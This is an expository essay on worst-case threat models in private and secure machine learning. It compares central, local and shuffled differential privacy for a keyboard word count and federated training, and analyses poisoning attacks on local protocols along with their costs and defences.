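# Worst-case adversary assumptions in secure and private machine learning: when they are too pessimistic and what relaxing them costs

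## Who is assumed to attack, and why the worst case became the default

Census tables, counts of how many people use a new word, and models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard all use data from many people. Anyone who designs such a system needs a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they can see and do, and whom they can work with. Research on secure and private machine learning usually assumes the worst case, in which any participant may send anything, no central party can be trusted with the data, and all the attackers work together. Each assumption strengthens the final guarantee but reduces accuracy, increases computing time, or both. Whether the stronger guarantee justifies these losses depends on which weaker assumptions are available and what happens if they turn out to be wrong.

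### A keyboard, a count and a model

Suppose a company with a server wants to learn something from n people, each with a phone. It may want a count, such as how many of them typed a particular new word this month, or a model, such as a next-word predictor trained on what they all type. Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, does both. The blog *Ted is writing things* includes Gboard's discovery of new words and its language models in a list of deployments. The company doesn't need to know what any one person typed for either task.

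For the count, each phone can send a yes or a no. The model takes more machinery. The usual method is federated learning, in which the raw data stays on the phones and only updates to a shared model travel. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical training round in five steps:

1. The server selects a sample of phones, perhaps only those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
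2. The selected phones download the current model and a training program.
3. Each phone runs the program on its own data and computes an update, meaning a change to the model's parameters that would fit this data better.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, in the simplest case by averaging.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

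A round typically involves 50 to 5,000 phones out of a population of a million or more. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days in total. Most proposed protections apply around step 4, where the server can clip large updates, add noise, or use cryptography that reveals only the total of the updates.

Keeping the raw data on the phone does not formally guarantee privacy, because the phone computes its update from private text. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) cites work in which attackers guessed the original data from such updates with high accuracy. Finished models also leak private data. The paper's example is a chatbot, made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, that repeated private conversations from its training data to its users.

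### Differential privacy, and where the noise goes in

Differential privacy (DP) is the standard way to put a limit on such leaks. It applies to any procedure M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

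The parameter ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent. At ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by up to about 22,000, a bound that by itself gives very little protection. The slack δ is roughly the allowed probability that the ε bound fails, and practitioners set it far below one over the number of people. Values of ε vary widely in real systems. In one group of Gboard models, ε ranges from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language.

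Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1. To hide that change, the server adds random noise from a Laplace distribution of width 1/ε, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. Moving the peak by 1 changes the density of the noise by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.5 the average error is 2, and 95 percent of published counts fall within 6 of the truth, whether n is a thousand or a hundred million.

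All this assumes the central model, in which the server holds the true answers and adds noise once, to the result. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, says this model requires trusting that the company won't look at or share the raw data and that nobody will hack the server. Differential privacy protects only the program's output. In the local model, every phone adds noise before sending its answer, so a thief who breaks into the server finds only noisy answers. The drawback is that the result contains noise from all n phones instead of one addition by the server, so its error grows with the number of users.

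Two systems with the same ε can therefore give very different protection. They can also differ in what counts as "one person's data". OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of taxi records in which a person may take up to ten trips. At the same ε, hiding a single trip takes a tenth of the noise needed to hide the person.

### What an attacker may do

A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. In the keyboard example, a semi-honest server runs the five steps as written and reads every update it receives. A malicious party, called Byzantine in the distributed systems literature, may deviate from the protocol in any way. A malicious client can attack the model in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts the data on its own phone and lets the training program run normally. In model poisoning, it skips the program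 and sends whatever update it likes, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can.

Collusion means that attackers pool what they know or coordinate what they send. For example, suppose a cryptographic protocol lets the server learn only the total of 1,000 clients' updates. If 999 of the clients tell the server what they sent, the server can subtract those updates from the total to get the last client's update. No protocol that outputs an exact sum can prevent this. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) sets this case aside as "hardly realistic" because there are many clients and they live in different places.

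The local model of differential privacy builds the worst case, in which all other parties collude, into its definition. *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states this definition using each party's view, meaning the party's own input and every message it sends or receives. A protocol is locally private if, for each user, the combined view of everyone else is differentially private with respect to that user's data.

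### Three assumptions and two harms

An attack can violate users' privacy, by letting someone learn about a particular person, or the system's integrity, by making the count wrong or the model misbehave. The three default assumptions relate to these harms differently.

| Default assumption | Harm it mainly guards against | Examples of a weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clients are malicious | Loss of integrity | Few clients attack, or they can only poison their own data |
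| No intermediary is trustworthy with data | Loss of privacy | A server or a chip that follows its instructions |
| All attackers collude | Both | Two servers that do not talk, or a limit on the size of a coalition |

The division is not clean, because malicious clients can also harm other people's privacy when a protocol relies on each phone for a share of the noise. Cheu (2022), in *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model*, analyzes this for systems with a shuffler, an intermediary that strips identities from messages and permutes them. Malicious users in these systems do the most harm to privacy by dropping out, which removes their noise. A hostile server can also ruin a model as easily as it can read updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, study clients who both disrupt training and pass the server secrets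 that help it uncover other clients' data.

It is still useful to distinguish the harms, because protecting against one can make the other worse. Cheu notes that locally private protocols are easier to manipulate. When every honest answer is very noisy, a few carefully chosen false answers can skew the estimate more than false data alone would.

### Why researchers assume the worst

The worst case became the default largely because methods that assumed weaker attackers failed. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. For $20, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, compared them with the voter roll of the city of Cambridge. Six people in the city shared Governor William Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, which identified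 Weld's record. The release was safe only against someone who did not have the voter roll, and nobody had stated that assumption. Fioretto and colleagues see the same flaw in many later failures, where the designers never specified which attacks their method was meant to resist.

Differential privacy removes the need to guess. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it does not depend on the data being typical. It holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the algorithm in full, and neither a cleverer attack nor a new public database can weaken it later. *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) makes the point about outside knowledge precise. Whatever the attacker believed beforehand, the conclusions they draw with a person's data in the dataset and without it differ by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. (The difference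 here is a distance between probability distributions, which can never exceed 1, so this particular bound is empty once ε passes 0.69.)

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the effects of taking part in a study, which is narrower than it may sound. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen just the same if that smoker had not taken part. This is not a leak under differential privacy, and no useful study could avoid it.

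Repeated releases are another reason for caution. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more, and announces $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns $630,000, though each figure looked harmless on its own. Under differential privacy, two releases with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, so nobody has to foresee which releases an attacker will combine. The total still grows with each release, and Dwork and Roth stress that too many overly accurate answers will destroy privacy under any method.

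Irreversible harm is another reason to assume the worst case, and it is a stronger reason for privacy than for integrity. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the social security numbers, birth dates and addresses of 147 million people, who cannot change their birth dates. Companies usually release models in stages, so that they can withdraw a poisoned one before it reaches many users.

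For integrity, the main argument for assuming the worst case is that one proof also covers weaker attackers. A defence that stops clients who see the whole model and send arbitrary updates also stops clients who see less or can only poison their data. Avent and colleagues make this argument, but add that this Byzantine model may be too strong where data poisoning is the real threat, and that a defence built for the weaker attacker might work better.

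These arguments do not all support the same assumptions. The Weld case and the salary example show that it is unwise to guess what a reader of published results already knows. The central model, with its trusted server, already protects fully against such readers. Neither example gives a reason to distrust the server, or to expect 999 phone owners to conspire against one other. Those assumptions need separate evidence about breaches, legal pressure, insiders and the cost of controlling many devices.

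It is also possible to protect against the worst case. Harvard University's *Other Distributed DP Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, recalls a theorem from the 1980s: given secure cryptography, a group can jointly compute any efficiently computable function and reveal nothing but the result, even if all but one of its members deviate from the protocol together. Running a central algorithm this way would give central accuracy without a trusted server. However, according to NIST, secure computation is in most cases several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. The slides list the usual ways to make it more efficient. One is to narrow the task to something simple, such as a sum. The others relax the threat model by assuming that attackers follow the protocol, that coalitions are limited in size, or that trusted hardware is available.

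### Four questions for a weaker assumption

A reader of NIST's guide commented that assuming a server cannot be hacked, or that intermediaries are unlikely to collude, defeats the purpose of threat modelling. The reply conceded that such assumptions will not always hold, and said the guide stated them openly for that reason, so that readers could judge them for each deployment. Judging them requires knowing how much accuracy or efficiency the weaker assumption gains, what happens if it is false, whether protection then shrinks gradually or vanishes at once, and whether anyone would notice.

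The central model gives the smallest error that differential privacy allows. But if the server is not trustworthy, privacy fails completely rather than gradually, because whoever controls the server has every raw answer, and users may never find out.

Other designs still protect some privacy when their assumptions fail. Avent and colleagues describe a system that guarantees one ε as long as the attacker controls no more than a given fraction of the clients, and a larger but still finite ε beyond that fraction. They recommend designing for this deliberately and call it "privacy in depth". For example, phones that rely on a secure chip on the server should send it model updates rather than raw text, so that less leaks if the chip fails.

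Some attacks are easier to detect than others. A semi-honest server sends exactly the messages it should, so nobody can tell from them that it is trying to learn private data. A client that sends garbage may noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, but one that plants a backdoor, which makes the model respond wrongly to a few chosen inputs, can leave overall accuracy intact. Cryptographers have a separate model for parties who would cheat if they could do so undetected but are deterred by the risk of being caught, as a company with a reputation to lose might be. Protocols that are secure against such parties can be much more efficient than those that must withstand any malicious party.

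## Local differential privacy: the error that comes from trusting no one

In the local model, protecting against a dishonest server reduces accuracy. This loss is easiest to see in the keyboard company's simpler task, counting how many of n people typed a new word.

### Randomized response

The oldest local method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. Each phone holds a bit x, which is 1 if its owner typed the word and 0 otherwise. It reports the true bit with probability p = e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite bit with probability 1−p. At ε = 1, p is about 0.73. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.525, barely better than a coin toss. Someone who typed the word is p/(1−p) = e^ε times as likely to report a 1 as someone who didn't, which is the maximum ratio that ε-differential privacy allows.

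The raw total of these reports is badly biased. If none of 10,000 people typed the word, about 2,700 phones would still report a 1 at ε = 1. The server knows p, so it can correct for this:

1. A phone with bit x sends a report whose average value is (1−p) + (2p−1)x.
2. The server subtracts 1−p from each report and divides by 2p−1, which equals (e^ε−1)/(e^ε+1). The result now averages exactly x, and the sum over all phones averages the true count.
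3. A single report has variance p(1−p). Dividing the report by 2p−1 divides its variance by (2p−1)², which gives e^ε/(e^ε−1)².
4. The phones randomize independently, so their variances add up to n·e^ε/(e^ε−1)².

With n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the estimated count in the local model has a variance of about 9,200 and a standard deviation of about 96. If a trusted server instead adds Laplace noise once to the true count, the standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4. If 50 people typed the word, their count would be clearly distinguishable from the noise in the central model but not in the local model.

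| Number of phones (ε = 1) | Central standard deviation | Local standard deviation | Local, as a share of all phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 96 | 0.96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 960 | 0.096% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.4 | 9,600 | 0.0096% |

The local error grows as √n, where n is the number of users, so it shrinks as a share of the population. With 100 million phones, if one person in a thousand typed a word, the server can estimate the number who typed it to within about 10 percent. It still can't distinguish a word that 5,000 people typed from noise.

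### Why a better protocol cannot remove the error

Randomized response is already a good choice. If every phone added Laplace noise to its bit instead, the squared error would be 2n/ε², as Ghazi and colleagues note. At ε = 1, that is about twice the squared error of randomized response. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) proves that randomized response is exactly optimal when each party holds a single independent bit, even among protocols where the parties exchange messages back and forth.

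Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*, proved that the squared error of a count over n people in the local model must be at least of order n. To see why, suppose each person's bit is a fair coin toss and the server has read every message. Privacy allows the messages to move the odds on any one bit from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, so at ε = 1 the server can be at most 73 percent sure of each bit. The bits are still independent given the messages, so their remaining variances add up to at least n·e^ε/(1+e^ε)². For 10,000 people at ε = 1, that leaves a standard deviation of at least 44 in the count, whatever the server does with the messages. A trusted server avoids this limit because it sees the bits themselves, so the only uncertainty in its answer is the noise it adds.

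The argument relies on the worst-case assumption that the server sees everything the other users know. Phones that share secrets with one another can draw noise that mostly cancels in the total, but each person's privacy then depends on other people keeping those secrets.

### From counts to models

The gap is wider for model training. An update is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter of the model, and the server estimates the average of n such lists. Suppose each phone first shrinks its update to a length of at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error of the average is d/(nε²) in the local model and d/(n²ε²) in the central model. These rates are the errors that Ghazi and colleagues give for sums of vectors, divided by n².

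For a model with a million parameters and a training round with 5,000 phones (the upper end of the typical range), the squared error in the local model at ε = 1 is about 200. The noise in the average therefore has length about 14, while the true average has length at most 1. In the central model the noise has length 0.2. To bring the noise down to length 1, a trusted server needs about 1,000 phones and the local model needs a million. These figures are for one round, and training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds that must share the privacy budget.

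Using the rounds more cleverly also has limits. *General Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Federated Learning with Arbitrary Public-Transcript Interactions* (Li, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error when each client holds several samples and must protect every one of them from readers of the public messages. The bound holds for any number of rounds, even if each round adapts to the earlier ones and clients reuse their data, and its applications include mean estimation.

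Some tasks with many items have much smaller errors under local privacy. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) lists the best possible local errors for several of them. When a server estimates how common each of d words is, the largest error on any single word grows only as √(log d), so enlarging the dictionary increases it very little. The sum of the errors over all the words grows in proportion to d. A server using the local model can therefore pick out the most popular words from a long list, but its estimates for the vocabulary as a whole are poor.

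### Who deployed it, and what they use now

The first large deployments were for questions of this less demanding kind. Google (2014) announced RAPPOR, a system that extends randomized response to collect statistics from the Chrome browser, and remarked that hardly anyone had used differential privacy in practice before. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, report that Google used local differential privacy to collect the default homepages of Chrome users, Microsoft to collect statistics on application use in Windows 10, and Apple to measure the popularity of emojis on iOS.

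Cheu and colleagues give several reasons for the appeal of local differential privacy. A company can explain the trust assumptions to a novice. It never holds the raw data, so it has less to safeguard, legally as well as technically. The protocols are also simple and need little communication or computing power.

Chrome has since moved away from RAPPOR. Kochi (2018), in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, deleted the RAPPOR code for two web features in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, because the developers had switched to another metrics system called UKM. According to a later forum post, *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*, the rest of the code was eventually removed too, and the poster could find no announcement of it. The post is weak evidence of a complete removal, though it is consistent with the earlier change. It also quotes Google as saying it was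 expanding its use of differential privacy in Maps and the Assistant, but the quotation doesn't specify the local model.

Apple still collects noisy answers from devices, and describes the method in a post about Genmoji, its feature for generating custom emoji from a written prompt. It asks randomly chosen devices, whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics, whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt. A device either answers truthfully or sends a random answer, which may name another fragment or none. Apple adds enough randomness that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. The noise that protects individuals also hides rare terms, which is acceptable here because Apple only wants to know the common ones.

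Apple has extended the method to email without collecting any emails. It generates synthetic messages on many topics and sends numerical summaries of them to some participating devices. Each device compares these summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which synthetic message is closest. Apple then uses the most popular synthetic messages to train or test its models. This turns a question about long private texts into a vote among a fixed list of options, which the local model can handle. Apple (2025) confirmed in a privacy notice dated December 12 that it still collects aggregate trends from users who opt in.

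### One false report can count as ten

So far every phone has followed the protocol. If some don't, the correction that removes the bias from honest reports gives false ones extra weight. It turns a report of 1 into 1/(1−e^−ε) and a report of 0 into −1/(e^ε−1), which are 1.6 and −0.6 at ε = 1, and 10.5 and −9.5 at ε = 0.1. An honest phone randomizes its report, so the corrected value equals its true bit on average. A malicious phone can skip the randomization and always report 1, which counts as 1.6 users at ε = 1 and 10.5 users at ε = 0.1.

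Falsifying only the data has less effect. A phone that starts with a 1 when its owner never typed the word, but randomizes that bit as the protocol requires, adds 1 to the count on average. A false bit has the same effect in the central model, where the server can reject anything other than a 0 or a 1.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 phones always report 1, though none of their owners typed the word. At ε = 1, they add about 158 to the estimate, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 million phones, 1 percent of them malicious, the noise is only about 0.01 percent of the population, but the false reports still add 1.6 percentage points.

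Cheu and colleagues proved that all non-interactive local protocols, in which users send their messages without reacting to one another's, have this weakness. If m of the n users are malicious, the error in an estimated share is at least of order 1/(ε√n) + m/(εn). The first term is the ordinary noise, and the second is 1/ε times the error that the malicious users could cause by lying about their data.

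The proof uses the fact that any ε-private way of reporting one bit is equivalent to randomized response followed by processing that doesn't use the original bit, so an attack on randomized response carries over to every other protocol. Cheu and colleagues then showed that if m randomly chosen users all report 1, the server cannot reliably distinguish the resulting messages from those of an entirely honest population in which more people have a 1. Filtering suspicious reports or using a robust aggregation rule therefore cannot solve the problem.

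Larger sets of possible answers make it worse. When the server estimates the frequencies of d words, malicious users can shift the whole distribution by about √d/ε times their share of the population. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, roughly 1 percent of the users can make the estimated frequencies worthless. At ε = 0.1, about 0.1 percent can. (These figures leave out constants and a logarithmic factor.)

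Protocols that are equally accurate when everyone is honest can differ greatly in how much damage malicious users can do. The simplest extension of randomized response sends one noisy bit for every word, which lets malicious users do about √d times more damage than necessary. The most resistant protocols use public random numbers to reduce each user's report to a single bit, so a malicious user can do less harm.

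### Attacks that promote a chosen item

The attackers above try to make the estimate as wrong as possible. Cao and colleagues studied attackers with a more practical goal, such as making a phishing page look like a popular homepage. Their attacker adds fake users and has each one send the report that most raises the estimates for the items the attacker wants to promote.

Suppose 5 percent of the users in a standard protocol that sends one noisy bit per item are fake and want to promote an item with a true share of 1 percent. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the item's estimated share rises by about 16 percentage points at ε = 1 and by about 25 at ε = 0.5. If the fake users only claimed to have the item and then followed the protocol, the estimate would rise by about 5 points. Cao and colleagues proved for three protocols that a smaller ε always makes the attack stronger, and they call this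 a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy. The attack grows stronger because the server gives each report more weight as ε shrinks, while the best false report stays the same.

They also tested the attack on finding the most popular items, using synthetic data, records from the San Francisco Fire Department and US census data. When 5 percent of users were fake, ten randomly chosen items all entered the top 15 on each dataset. Their defences had mixed results. For the protocol with one bit per item, the server could recognize almost all the fake users, and the attacker's gain fell to nearly zero. For another standard protocol, which compresses answers with a hash function, the estimated frequencies of ten chosen items still rose by a total of 43 percentage points after the server tried to remove fake users and rescaled the estimates to add up to 1.

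Rescaling can even help the attacker. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (Liao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies questions such as what share of people fall within a given range of ages or salaries. Many protocols for these questions adjust the noisy estimates by subtracting the same amount from all of them and setting negative results to zero, so that the total is 1. If fake users push a few estimates high enough, this step wipes out much of what the honest users reported. In the experiments, which mostly used ε = 1 and 10 percent fake users, a fake user had five to ten times the influence of a normal one. With five times the influence, 10 percent fake users can raise an answer from 10 percent to 60 percent.

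Liao and colleagues also designed statistical tests to detect the attack, and then a version of the attack that evades them. For one family of protocols, the tests flagged this version in about 5 percent of trials, roughly as often as they raised false alarms. The least affected protocol was one in which each user sends a single bit and the server skips the rescaling, which agrees with the advice of Cheu and colleagues. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) studies attacks on protocols that count the triangles in a network, meaning groups of three people who are all connected to one another.

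How worrying these results are depends on how many fake users an attacker can afford. Liao and colleagues considered attacks in which 5 to 20 percent of users are fake, and dismissed shares of 1 percent or less as having minimal effect. They seem to have dismissed the smaller shares too quickly, because a multiplier of five to ten would still move an answer by 5 to 10 percentage points if it held at 1 percent. Cao and colleagues cite black-market prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. If submitting a report requires only an account, an attacker would pay between about $160,000 and $2.6 million to make 5 percent of all users fake in a system with 100 million genuine users. The price would be much higher if every report had to come from a separate physical phone.

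Where manipulation is a concern, Cheu and colleagues recommend forcing phones to randomize correctly. Software attestation can do this by having each device prove that it is running the approved program. Cryptographic protocols can also do it by preventing users from choosing the outcome of the random draw. The alternative is to leave the purely local model, for example by adding a shuffler or computing the sum cryptographically, although protocols with a shuffler are also vulnerable to manipulation. Most of these remedies rely on a trusted component, such as a chip or an intermediary, which the local model was supposed to make unnecessary.

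### What the local model gets in return

Despite these drawbacks, the local model has no single point of failure. Cao and colleagues present it as an answer to breaches like the one at Equifax. Its protection doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, so it also survives a dishonest employee, a court order or a sale of the company to a less careful owner. None of the weaker assumptions can offer quite as much protection.

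Users still rely on the software on their phones to add the noise, and the company that collects the reports often writes that software. This requires less trust than sending raw data to a server, because outside researchers can examine a program that runs on millions of phones but can't see what a company does with raw data after it arrives.

Manipulating the results doesn't weaken honest users' privacy, because each phone's own noise protects its owner whatever the other phones send. A company that discovers a manipulated emoji ranking can discard it and run the poll again, though this uses some more of the privacy budget. The damage is harder to undo if the company acts on a result before anyone checks it, for example if a browser recommends a phishing page because the page appeared to be popular.

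## How a shuffler that follows the protocol reduces the noise

In the local model, each phone adds enough noise to protect its owner from a server that knows which phone sent which report. A shuffler hides from the server which phone sent each report, so each phone can add much less noise for the same protection. With 10,000 phones at ε = 1, this cuts the standard deviation of the keyboard company's count from 96 to 18 or less, and the error hardly grows as more phones join.

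### The path of a report

The shuffler is a separate service that sits between the phones and the company's server, here called the analyst. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) describes the usual arrangement:

1. The analyst publishes an encryption key. Anyone can encrypt a message with it, but only the analyst can decrypt the result.
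2. Each phone randomizes its answer, for example by randomized response, encrypts it with this key and sends it to the shuffler.
3. The shuffler, which can't read the reports, removes the senders' identities, puts the reports in random order and forwards them.
4. The analyst decrypts the reports and computes an estimate.

*Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design at Google as Encode, Shuffle, Analyze. The shuffler deletes each report's arrival time, position in the queue and internet address. It also waits, perhaps for a day, until it has a large batch, because shuffling a single report does not hide who sent it. The phones add a second layer of encryption that only the shuffler can remove, so nobody can skip the shuffling.

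The privacy guarantee assumes that the shuffler is semi-honest and does not collude with the analyst. A semi-honest shuffler may be curious about the reports, but it still removes the identities and permutes every batch at random. Only the shuffler knows who sent each report, and only the analyst knows what it contains. If the two colluded, they could link every report to its sender, and users would be protected only by the noise their own phones add, as *Enhancing Metric Privacy With a Shuffler* (2025) points out.

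Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, caution that the guarantee weakens as more users deviate from the protocol, because each person's report is hidden by noise that other users add. All phones must also use the same randomizer and message format, because a report in an unusual format would be traceable to its phone even after shuffling.

A company can build the shuffler as a mixnet, a series of servers that each remove one layer of encryption and permute the batch. The final order is random as long as at least one server follows the protocol and keeps its permutation secret. *How to Securely Shuffle?* (2025), a survey of such constructions, notes that most papers on shuffled computation assume an abstract shuffler, and that not every real shuffler suits every application. The accuracy figures below are for an ideal shuffler.

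### From RAPPOR to a theory of shuffling

Bittau and colleagues had spent three years running RAPPOR, Google's locally private system for Chrome, and their main complaint was the noise. They warned that an analysis of a billion reports could miss a signal that a million of them shared. They estimated that finding out which of a hundred system functions each of a thousand apps uses would take reports from a trillion users. Google's developers had failed to get useful results from RAPPOR in a substantial fraction of cases, partly because of the noise and partly because the system was hard to set up and its results were hard to interpret.

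Prochlo could add differential privacy at several points. Phones could randomize their reports, the shuffler could drop groups of similar reports smaller than a random minimum size, and the analyst could add noise to the published result. Bittau and colleagues left open how much privacy the first two steps, encoding and shuffling, could guarantee against an untrusted analyst.

In *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (2018), Cheu, Smith and colleagues formally defined the shuffle model and showed that it allows counts nearly as accurate as those in the central model. Independently, Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues proved in *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) that shuffling the inputs of any locally private method strengthens its guarantee, an effect called privacy amplification. For a local budget ε₀ below 1, the shuffled reports satisfy differential privacy with an ε of about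 ε₀/√n, ignoring a factor that depends on δ.

### The privacy blanket

Even if the shuffler removes names, the reports still need some noise, because a shuffled list of true bits would reveal the exact count, and exact totals can expose individuals. But they need less noise than in the local model. When every report is a 0 or a 1, a shuffled list contains no more information than the number of 1s, so the noise only has to hide one person's effect on the total, as Cheu and colleagues observed.

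Balle and colleagues explain how it does so with an argument that they call the privacy blanket. Think of randomized response as a choice between noise and truth. With probability γ the phone ignores its owner's bit and reports a fair coin toss, and otherwise it reports the true bit. In the local model at ε = 1, γ is 0.54, so about 5,400 of 10,000 phones send pure noise. With a shuffler, the argument for a smaller γ goes as follows:

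1. Choose one person to attack. Suppose the analyst already knows everyone else's true bit, and also knows which phones tossed a coin. A real analyst knows less, so a guarantee against this one is enough.
2. If the target's phone tossed a coin, its report carries no information about the target.
3. If it told the truth, the analyst can cross off the truthful reports of all the others. What remains is a pile of coin tosses with the target's true bit somewhere among them.
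4. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of 1s and 0s in this pile. A short calculation with binomial coefficients shows that the pile is N₁/N₀ times as likely if the target's bit is 1 as if it is 0.
5. With many coin tosses, N₁ and N₀ are nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1. The designer picks γ large enough that the ratio leaves the range from e^−ε to e^ε with probability at most δ.

For ε up to 1, Balle and colleagues proved that a γ of about 28·ln(2/δ)/(nε²) is enough for yes-or-no reports. With 10,000 phones, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 4.1 percent, so about 400 phones send noise instead of 5,400. Their coin tosses split into roughly 200 of each kind, and the ratio would reach e only if the split were as uneven as 297 to 110. The required number of noisy phones, γn, doesn't depend on n, so about 400 would also be enough to protect a hundred million people at the same ε and δ.

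The argument extends beyond coin tosses. Balle and colleagues showed that any locally private randomizer is a mixture of two parts, one that draws from the same distribution regardless of the user's data, and one that depends on the data. The reports from the first part form the blanket.

### How much privacy shuffling adds

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020) sharpened this idea in *Hiding Among the Clones* by fitting the decomposition to the two values the attacker is trying to tell apart, instead of using one blanket for all possible values. If a randomizer has budget ε₀, no report is more than e^ε₀ times as likely under one input as under another. Each of the other phones therefore behaves, with probability e^−ε₀, as if it held one of these two values, chosen with equal probability. Its report is then a "clone" of one the target might have sent.

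About n·e^−ε₀ phones produce clones. The numbers of clones of the two kinds vary randomly by about the square root of this figure, and the target adds just one more report. The target's relative effect is therefore about 1/√(n·e^−ε₀), or √(e^ε₀/n). The full theorem says that the shuffled reports are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8·√(e^ε₀·ln(4/δ)/n) + 8·e^ε₀/n)).

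For ε₀ above 1, this is roughly √(e^ε₀·ln(1/δ)/n), up to a constant factor. The theorem requires ε₀ ≤ ln(n/(16·ln(2/δ))) and only one report per user. The randomizer may depend on earlier reports, but only if the users take part in a random order that the analyst doesn't know.

The limit on ε₀ is there partly to simplify the proof, but amplification does have a real limit close to it. Feldman and colleagues computed the exact ε for shuffled randomized response and found that amplification stops abruptly once ln(1/δ) reaches about n·e^−ε₀/2. At that point, the chance of having no clones of one kind also rises above δ, so the target may have nobody to hide among.

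Amplification with one message per user also needs a δ above zero. Balcer and Cheu proved in *Separating Local & Shuffled* that a single-message protocol with δ = 0 is no better than a local one. With δ = 0, the guarantee must hold even in the unlikely event that all n phones send the same message. Shuffling identical messages hides nothing, and changing one person's data changes the probability of this event by the same factor as the probability that their own phone sends that message. Each phone therefore needs the full local noise.

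Feldman and colleagues' main advance was the factor e^(ε₀/2). Erlingsson and colleagues' proof gives a factor of e^(3ε₀) when ε₀ is above 1, and Balle and colleagues' proof gives e^ε₀. At ε₀ = 3.5, Feldman and colleagues' factor is about 5.8, compared with about 36,000 for Erlingsson and colleagues and 33 for Balle and colleagues. Practical systems usually have an ε₀ around this size, because phones can add little noise only if ε₀ is large.

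### The count with 10,000 phones

How much noise must each phone add for the shuffled reports to reach ε = 1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶?

1. The theorem applies for ε₀ up to ln(10,000/(16 × 14.5)), which is 3.76.
2. Try ε₀ = 3.5, so that e^ε₀ is 33.1. The fraction in front of the bracket is then 0.94.
3. The two terms in the bracket are 8·√(33.1 × 15.2/10,000) = 1.79 and 8 × 33.1/10,000 = 0.03.
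4. The result is ln(1 + 0.94 × 1.82), which is almost exactly 1.

Each phone can therefore use ε₀ = 3.5. It reports the wrong bit 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in the local model at ε = 1. The standard deviation of the count is √n·e^(ε₀/2)/(e^ε₀ − 1), or 18. The same calculation for larger populations, with δ set to a hundredth of 1/n, gives these figures:

| Number of phones (ε = 1) | Budget ε₀ on each phone | Local standard deviation | Shuffled standard deviation | Central standard deviation |
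|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 96 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7 | 960 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 12.1 | 9,600 | 23 | 1.4 |

The error with shuffling grows only because δ shrinks. With 100 million phones, the company could use shuffling to estimate a count of 5,000 to within about 1 percent, though that count is too small to detect through the local model's noise.

The shuffled figures are also higher than they need to be, because the theorem has to hold for every local method. The 400 coin tosses of Balle and colleagues correspond to a standard deviation of about 15 for 10,000 phones. For randomized response, one can also calculate ε directly from the binomial distribution, since the analyst learns only the number of 1s. This allows an ε₀ of about 5.7, which is outside the theorem's range, and gives a standard deviation of about 6. That is still four times the standard deviation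 in the central model, but a word that 50 people typed stands out clearly.

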